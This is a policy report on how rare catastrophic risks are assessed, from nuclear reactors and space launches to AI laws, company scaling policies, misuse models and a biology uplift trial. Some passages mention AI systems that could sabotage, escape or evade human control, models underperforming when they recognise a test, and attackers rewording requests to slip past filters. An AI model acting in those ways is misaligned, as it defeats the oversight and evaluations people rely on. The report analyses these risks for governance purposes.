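In 1986, after trying out an earlier version in 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical goals for reactors. An average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 percent. The NRC explains that the policy statement containing the goals was not a regulation, but it shaped the guidelines for deciding whether to order improvements at existing plants.

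If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal allows a risk of one in 2 million. If one in 500 dies of cancer, the second allows one in 500,000. Both limits are for an average individual's risk, so they hardly depend on how many people would die at once.

Suppose a million people live near the reactor in the earlier worked case, including all 1,160 who would die of cancer after the accident. The neighbours' average risk is then one in 86 million a year. It would be the same if the accident were a hundred times less likely but killed 116,000 of them. The reactor would still meet the cancer goal by a factor of more than 100, even though the accident would kill more than a tenth of the people nearby.

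### Launching nuclear material

The Trump administration's 2019 presidential memorandum *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* sets probability guidelines for each mission according to the dose a member of the public might receive.

| Dose to any member of the public | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| 25 millirem to 5 rem | One in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | One in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | One in 100,000 |

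By the NRC's risk figure, a dose of 5 rem adds about a 0.3 percent chance of fatal cancer, and 25 rem adds about 1.5 percent. As in the Dutch formula, the permitted probability falls faster than the harm rises.

These guidelines also do not depend on how many people an accident would hurt. A one in 200,000 chance of an accident meets them whether it would give 30 rem to one fisherman or a lethal dose to everyone on a crowded beach. The guidelines set no limit on very small doses, even to very large populations. For example, they would not limit the worst accident NASA considered for Cassini if nobody received more than 25 millirem.

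The memorandum's rules on who should decide are better. A government launch needs the president's authorization if the chance of a dose above 25 rem is one in a million or more. The White House science office can normally give that authorization on the president's behalf. A launch with a one in 500,000 chance would meet the guideline but still need White House authorization. More senior officials are therefore involved even when the probability is well below the guideline, while under NEPA an agency can use a low probability to avoid a full study.

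An interagency board must also review such launches. It looks for gaps in the safety analysis but doesn't make its own calculations. The analysis must include the number of people who might receive more than 5 rem, so the officials who decide at least see that number.

### Precaution and maximin

The limits described so far require an estimate of probability. The precautionary principle is meant for dangers that scientists don't understand well enough to make one. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) says that the strongest form of the principle puts the burden of proof on people who create a potential risk, and calls for regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. One motive for the principle is that people have often disregarded early warnings and suffered avoidable damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

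Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all". For example, a ban on nuclear power might mean more deaths from coal smoke, and nobody can prove that the ban is safe either.

Maximin is a more precise rule. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, retells an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a gunshot wound, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

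The example works because the extra $50 matters so little. The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. If the gains matter, the rule can give silly answers. Sunstein imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, and maximin would ban it because of the possible loss.

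Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- It is highly improbable, but so bad that removing it may still be worthwhile in terms of expected value.
- The probabilities have a fat tail, so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
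- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Under the first two conditions, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well support the same precaution, so maximin adds little. A fat tail also affects calculations of expected harm, as Weitzman showed. The case for maximin therefore depends mainly on the last condition, complete ignorance of the probabilities. Sunstein thinks this is rare, because analysts can usually give at least a range. With a range, break-even analysis may be enough to decide.

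Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, because anyone following it would give up almost certain wealth to avoid a one in a million chance of something terrible. Sunstein answers that this example assumes known probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases where no probabilities are available.

A harder objection is that every option may have a catastrophic worst case. If a city builds a laboratory for influenza research, a virus might escape and kill 80 million people. If it doesn't, a natural pandemic might kill 81 million for lack of a vaccine that the laboratory would have developed. Under maximin, the city should build the laboratory because of a small difference between two guesses, even if the escape were a thousand times more likely than the natural pandemic.

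Gardiner replies that only realistic threats should count. This resembles the Council on Environmental Quality's 1986 requirement of credible scientific evidence, and it would exclude some far-fetched scenarios. But, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is making a rough judgment about its probability. The reply also doesn't help if both pandemics are realistic.

Sunstein would also ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what would be lost by avoiding it. For the laboratory, the difference of a million deaths is tiny compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so maximin should not decide the choice. If a remote site would make a large outbreak less severe and hardly slow the research, the city could choose that site without knowing the probability of an escape. These questions help less when both options could kill millions and both offer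 large benefits. Sunstein mentions AI as a possible case of this kind, although others have proposed numerical limits for it. He calls the end of his essay a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

Precaution can also be defended without relying on maximin. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) notes that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. A rule that favours precaution could correct for both habits, though it might overcorrect where the public is already frightened.

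### The same risk under each rule

The table compares two hypothetical sites, one with 100 neighbours and one with a million. Each site has a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would kill all its neighbours with radiation. To apply the space guidelines, the table treats each year as one government launch.

| Rule | 100 deaths | One million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of one in a million | At the limit | At the limit |
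| Dutch formula | 10 times too likely | A billion times too likely |
| British test | Tolerable, if further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth | The same, but each cut is worth 10,000 times as much |
| NRC goal for prompt deaths | Twice the goal | Twice the goal |
| Space-launch guidelines | Within the guideline, but the White House decides | Within the guideline, but the White House decides |
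| Maximin | Reject if another option has a less bad worst case | Reject if another option has a less bad worst case |

The expected harm is 0.0001 deaths a year at the smaller site and one death a year at the larger. Only the Dutch and British rules take that difference into account, and they do so to very different degrees. For an accident that kills a million people, the Dutch formula allows a frequency of one in 10¹⁵ a year. Nobody could show that a laboratory that might start a pandemic meets that limit, so the formula would effectively ban it. The British test would let the laboratory operate but require it to spend much more on safety.

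The referral rule for space launches seems the most useful model for such a laboratory, provided it also accounts for how many people could die. Analysts would only have to judge whether the chance of a mass-casualty accident was above a low threshold. If they could not rule out that it was, the decision would go to officials who answer to more of the people at risk.

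## What AI laws and company policies require to be assessed

NEPA rarely applies when a company releases an AI model in the United States. It covers major federal actions, and since 2023 its text has excluded private projects with little or no federal funding. A reactor gets an EIS because the NRC has to license it, and a government spacecraft that carries plutonium may need the president's authorization. A company normally needs no federal permit to release a model, so there is usually no federal agency decision that NEPA could cover.

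That would change if the government built the model itself. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of thinking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* (2025) argues that such a project would trigger NEPA and many other environmental laws. The think tank is worried about construction delays, not about what AGI might do to people, and mostly looks for exemptions and waivers that would let the government build enormous data centres quickly.

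An environmental review of a data centre is also very different from a review of the model that runs in it. Analysts would estimate the centre's electricity and water use, its noise, and the exhaust from its backup generators. The agency could probably treat any later use of the model to make a virus as a separate matter under the Supreme Court's 2025 railway ruling.

A government AGI project would make it harder to assess the facility separately from the model, because the project's purpose would be to build the model. The environmental impact statement for the Boston laboratory covered escaped pathogens as well as the building. But an agency could still argue, as the Third Circuit did about terrorism, that a criminal who misused the model would break the causal chain between the project and the harm. The agency might then study cooling water at length and include very little about the model.

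### When governments use AI

Governments have more rules for assessing the AI they use themselves. In April 2025, OMB told federal agencies to write an impact assessment for any "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must record the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, possible effects and costs, and an official must accept the remaining risk. If the system does not meet OMB's minimum practices, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

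These rules suit a program that ranks hospital patients for treatment. They include no special instructions for unlikely disasters and don't apply to what a company sells to everyone else.

In a 2021 concept paper, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary guidance on AI risk, mentioned managing the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems". Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) found that NIST had described catastrophes as a challenge without giving detailed guidance on them, so they drafted some in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They wanted impact assessments to include factors that could lead to catastrophe and to rate harm on a scale that extends to society as a whole. Where nobody could yet measure the probability, they would accept a documented procedure that an auditor could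 check.

Canada's federal departments have to complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions about people. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the total score places the system in one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Strong mitigation reduces the score by 15 percent, which would move a system at 58 percent of the maximum from level III to level II.

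The questionnaire also covers whether the department considered a process without automation, and what would happen if it didn't go ahead with the system. Few AI rules require even this much consideration of alternatives. But the score is a sum of points for features of the system and doesn't multiply harm by probability, so a small chance of mass death would hardly change it.

The EU's AI Act also covers private companies. Once its duties on high-risk systems apply, the makers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices will have to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a rare disaster can count in principle. But whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended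 use, so a general chatbot would not be classed as high-risk just because it could explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The Act deals with such chatbots under separate rules for general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that this threshold captured all the frontier models of the time.

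The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

Every signatory to the Code must manage four risks by default. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore can't use improbability as a reason to drop these risks at the start, whereas an American agency can do so with a reactor breach or a burst dam. This may be the Code's most useful feature for catastrophic risk.

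The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk, models how they might unfold and tests what the AI model can do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the signatory uses the findings to estimate the probability and severity of every identified risk. A company can give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, rate the risk as moderate or critical, or place it on a grid of likelihood and severity. A coarse grid can hide a rare disaster, as it can in an environmental assessment.

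The company compares its estimate with risk tiers it has set in advance. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, although a company may add other measures, including estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a template with sample wording, based on a draft of the Code. Its unacceptable tier for cyber risk describes a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. The template includes the probability and scale of harm among the reasons for choosing a tier, but it defines the tier by capability.

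The company does its full assessment just before release. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, it takes its safeguards into account and adds a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for the chance that users will get around the safeguards. If its tests tend to understate what a model can do, the company should treat a tier as reached when the results come close to it. These steps address the problem that Ord and colleagues raised about particle colliders, which is that the assessment itself may be wrong.

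A signatory to the Code may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes this as a go/no-go decision that applies to development and use as well as release. This requirement is much stronger than NEPA's, which covers only study and disclosure. But the Code has no equivalent of the Dutch formula for chemical sites. Each company writes and justifies its own definition of acceptable risk, so two companies could find the same risk and reach opposite decisions. The Code also has no separate step for comparing a release with a delay or a less capable model.

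### Three state laws

In September 2025, California became the first US state to pass a safety law for frontier models, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed, and all three states now use essentially the same definition of catastrophic risk. The text of California's law is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

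A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
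- escape the control of its developer or user

Both parts are necessary, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if either would do.

New York's law originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This version also banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

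The ban might have covered unlikely disasters, because even a small chance of killing a million people can be an unreasonable risk. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and a rare catastrophe is by definition improbable. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither the ban nor the phrase "probable consequence".

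| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
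| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and decide whether to release a model. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of each new model's catastrophic risks, but they can wait until the day they release the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. For models they use internally, they must regularly send the state summaries of the risks, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

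None of the laws sets a minimum probability or requires developers to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths, but a developer could argue that a chance so small is not "material". The threshold of 50 victims is low enough to include every disaster relevant to this report, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that kills 60 people from one that kills 60 million. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a hundred separate poisonings that each killed ten people would not count.

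The laws leave out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. This is a simple test of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what would exist without it. If a textbook already gives the same instructions, the model adds little risk. But the other source can't be a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't leave out a risk because a competitor's model gives the same information.

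Illinois is the first state to require audits by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

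The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require, not whether the risk is acceptable. Akerman, a law firm, compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks but doesn't forbid bad investments. A developer could set its danger threshold unreasonably high, never reach it and still pass the audit.

The laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so its promises are enforceable until it changes them. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. These rules give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The fines are too small to change that, since even a $3 million fine is less than 1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

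### Company policies

State legislators borrowed much of this approach from the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the state laws do, as the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. The company addresses the state laws' thresholds in separate documents. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since.

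Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. The first is for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's planned safeguards include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), restricted access, and security against theft of the model. The second is for models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

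The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates research. A model would reach it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

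For each threshold, the policy lists in separate columns what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing type of protection to more uses of its models. It thinks the industry should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model.

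Anthropic (2026) attributes the gap to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore says it cannot commit to the stricter column on its own, although it has made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same. It also says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate.

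Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which are meant to assess the overall level of risk and also explain its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify that risk. This is closer to a cost-benefit analysis than anything in the state laws, though the company's policy assigns no monetary value to a life and sets no maximum acceptable probability.

GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both seem fair. The collective action problem is real, because safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model without any. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, no company's limit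 holds. The company making the argument also profits from going ahead.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could strengthen existing ways of causing such harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

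The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

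The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, and also covers models that might evade human control. Several levels refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is at least the language of probability and marginal risk, but the framework doesn't specify how much expected harm would meet the threshold. It notes that one company's security measures protect society much less if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

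Marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A fixed date matters because small increases can add up unnoticed when developers compare each model only with its predecessor. If each new model were 10 percent more helpful to an attacker than the last, ten such increases would make models 2.6 times as helpful, though no single release would look alarming.

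The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each regime.

| Regime | Does it cover unlikely catastrophes? | Does it require estimates of probability and size? | Does it compare alternatives? | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Rarely for AI models, because most releases are private | No fixed requirement | Yes, in an EIS | No |
| US guidance on federal AI | Not specifically | No set method | Partly, through benefits and costs | Yes, for the agency's own use, unless it gets a waiver |
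| Canada's questionnaire | Not specifically | No, it produces a score | Briefly | It determines which duties apply |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | If reasonably foreseeable | Yes, by no set method | No | Yes, once the rules apply |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, four risks by default | Yes, in numbers or words | No separate step | Yes for signatories, by their own criteria |
| State laws | If "foreseeable and material" | No | No | Only the company's own framework |
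| Anthropic | Yes | An overall assessment, with no set limit | It considers benefits and competitors | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, in tracked categories | No, it uses capability thresholds | A competitor's release may count | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, in listed categories | It refers to expected harm without a figure | It notes that protection depends on others | Voluntary |

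### Capability thresholds or probabilities

Most of these regimes assess what a model can do, whereas a reactor's PRA produces a probability. One reason is that developers can test capabilities before release, by giving a model hard laboratory problems or comparing how well novices do with and without its help. The chance that someone will use the model to start a pandemic also depends on how many people want to, how skilled they are and whether the police catch them, which no test of the model can measure. Developers also prefer not to publish a probability, which is understandable after the dispute over bird flu research.

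A threshold can also trigger precautions before anyone knows how likely the harm is, much as Tsuda's bulkhead rule presumes that certain harms are significant. And a company can choose its threshold years before it has a finished model to sell, when it has less reason to set a lenient one.

But risk depends on more than capability. If two models are equally good at virology, but one company blocks dangerous requests while the other lets anyone download its model and remove the safeguards, the second model is far more dangerous. Thresholds also give little information about models just below them. A hundred such models could together create more risk than one model just above the threshold, although none would trigger the extra safeguards.

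The tests depend partly on subjective judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that one of its models had not reached a threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Its current policy relies less on fixed safety levels and more on developers making a strong argument for safety, because the company can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company can also change the thresholds it sets. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for new biological weapons to reflect the threat better. This may well have been an improvement, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

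Words such as "significantly" also imply an unstated judgment about probability. A developer can't sensibly decide how much extra help to an attacker is too much without some idea of how often people would use the help and how many would die. It could make this judgment explicit by starting from a limit on risk. Suppose it would tolerate at most a one in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, and expects ten groups a year to make a serious attempt. Its model would reach that limit if it raised each group's chance of success by one in 100,000. The figure would be rough, but stating it would allow critics to dispute it.

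## Estimating the chance and size of mass harm from AI

Tests of what an AI model can do don't show how likely it is to contribute to a mass killing. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk by building causal models of misuse, applying methods from reactor safety, and asking experts.

### A model of misuse

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks a year by their chance of success and by the harm each success would do. They do this once with AI and once without, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. If AI changes only the chance of success, the calculation for a weapon is

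extra deaths a year = people who might try × share who try each year × added chance of success × deaths per success

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who might try | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who try each year | One in 10,000 | One in 1,000 | One in 100 |
| Added chance of success | One in a million | One in 100,000 | One in 10,000 |
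| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Extra deaths a year | 0.0001 | 10 | 1 million |

The highest answer is ten billion times the lowest, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 10,000.

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once. Suppose they are independent, each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. The 90 percent range for the answer then runs from about 0.02 to 4,400 deaths a year, which is still a 200,000-fold range. The average over all the possibilities is several thousand deaths a year, because a few very bad combinations account for most of it. An analyst who reported only the middle column would understate the expected harm several hundredfold.

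Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how people access the model. The adjustment is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 if only vetted customers can, and possibly more than 1 if people can download the model and remove its safeguards. They admit that these values are their own guesses.

For cyberattacks, analysts can compare at least some of the inputs with records. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that the most advanced models would add about $68 billion a year if open to the public. But they count no benefit from defenders who use AI, and almost three-quarters of the total comes from ordinary crime such as phishing, where they think AI defences are most mature.

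*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) finds that AI increases the risk in seven of the nine scenarios it examines. AI increases the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack, so a model that changes only one of these can miss part of the risk. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

Experts can carefully estimate the inputs for biological weapons, but there is almost no data from past attacks to check those estimates against. According to Anterola and colleagues, the number of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical.

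Analysts can at least divide an attack into stages. Suppose it has four, and the chances of getting through them are 50, 10, 5 and 10 percent. The whole attack then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of success. An AI that gave perfect advice on the first stage could at most double that chance, while one that raised the chance of getting through the third stage from 5 to 25 percent would make the attack five times as likely to succeed.

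AI models have so far helped most with information and planning, which is reassuring if physical work is the main obstacle. But Anterola and colleagues warn that this obstacle may be weaker than a simple chain of stages implies. If attackers have three independent ways through a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of success, their overall chance of getting through is 27 percent. Laboratory automation and AI design tools may also make the physical stages easier.

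### How much models help

The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

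Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus. The main test was whether they completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so they combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to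 more than a doubling.

Another sign of a modest benefit was that people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But they lost some faith in the models over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result would be easy to misuse in a causal model. An analyst who applied the 1.42 to each of three tasks in a row would conclude that AI makes success 2.9 times as likely, whereas Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 times for completing all three core tasks.

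The trial also leaves out much of what matters for a catastrophe. The participants were novices working alone, and a trained team might get much more from the same model because its members could recognise a wrong answer. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, and they could use AI only during the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and the models they tested date from mid-2025.

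Anterola and colleagues collect the findings that companies published on stronger models up to April 2026. In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 it did the same for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found that neither had reached its threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as reaching its "High" threshold, but said it did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5 had done so. Google DeepMind found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold.

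Test scores have risen faster than evidence of practical help. On a test of practical virology knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent, while human experts score about 22 percent. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic's testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without error margins, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

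None of these findings is a probability. If a company treats a threshold as reached because it can't rule that out, an attacker's chance of success might have risen from one in a million to two in a million, or from one in 100 to one in ten. Anthropic wrote of its threshold for known weapons that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". It also said that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, would already cover many models, but that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind. It expected to revise the wording.

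### Fault trees and an adversary that adapts

Another approach adapts the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that engineers use for reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents the adapted method as a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors list the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and the workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

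Because they have so few past failures to learn from, assessors put likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of giving exact values. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 0.37 percent, but their widths multiply when the probabilities are combined. If a path to harm has four steps and each step's probability could be anywhere within a tenfold band, the probability of the whole path has a 10,000-fold range.

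AI also lacks some of what makes PRA work for a reactor. Engineers can divide a power plant into pumps, valves and cables and look up how often each one fails, but nobody can divide a neural network this way, and its behaviour can change whenever the developer retrains it. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never thought of, for instance by meeting its objective through unexpected means.

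Human attackers cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer has two filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in 100. If the misses are random and independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But someone who rewords a request 1,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of success if the attempts are independent, and attackers who learn from refusals should do better. Once one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and it will almost always get through until the developer fixes the filters.

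Attackers can also change their plans in response to a new safeguard. If half of them use one route and half use another that is equally effective, a simple tree implies that closing the first route halves the risk. But if everyone then switches to the second route, the risk hardly changes. Reactor analysts can usually estimate the effect of a repair without this complication, because a pump that fails at random doesn't adapt.

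Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from other industries and concluded that fault trees and event trees may be "too simplistic" on their own. A catastrophe could involve politics and economics as well as a technical failure. They recommend combining several methods, including causal maps, which can show how events affect each other. A tree can still help a developer see which safeguards depend on the same assumption, but the probability it gives for an AI catastrophe deserves much less trust than one calculated for a nuclear reactor accident.

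### Asking insurers to price a story

A tree also can't include a disaster nobody has imagined, which is one reason Ord and colleagues gave for adding the chance of a flawed argument to any published probability. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose looking for such disasters systematically. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and damage of each. The two groups would repeat this, and officials or company leaders would use the combined results.

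The idea comes from a US terrorism-insurance programme, which asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions gave the size of the bomb, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods affected. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

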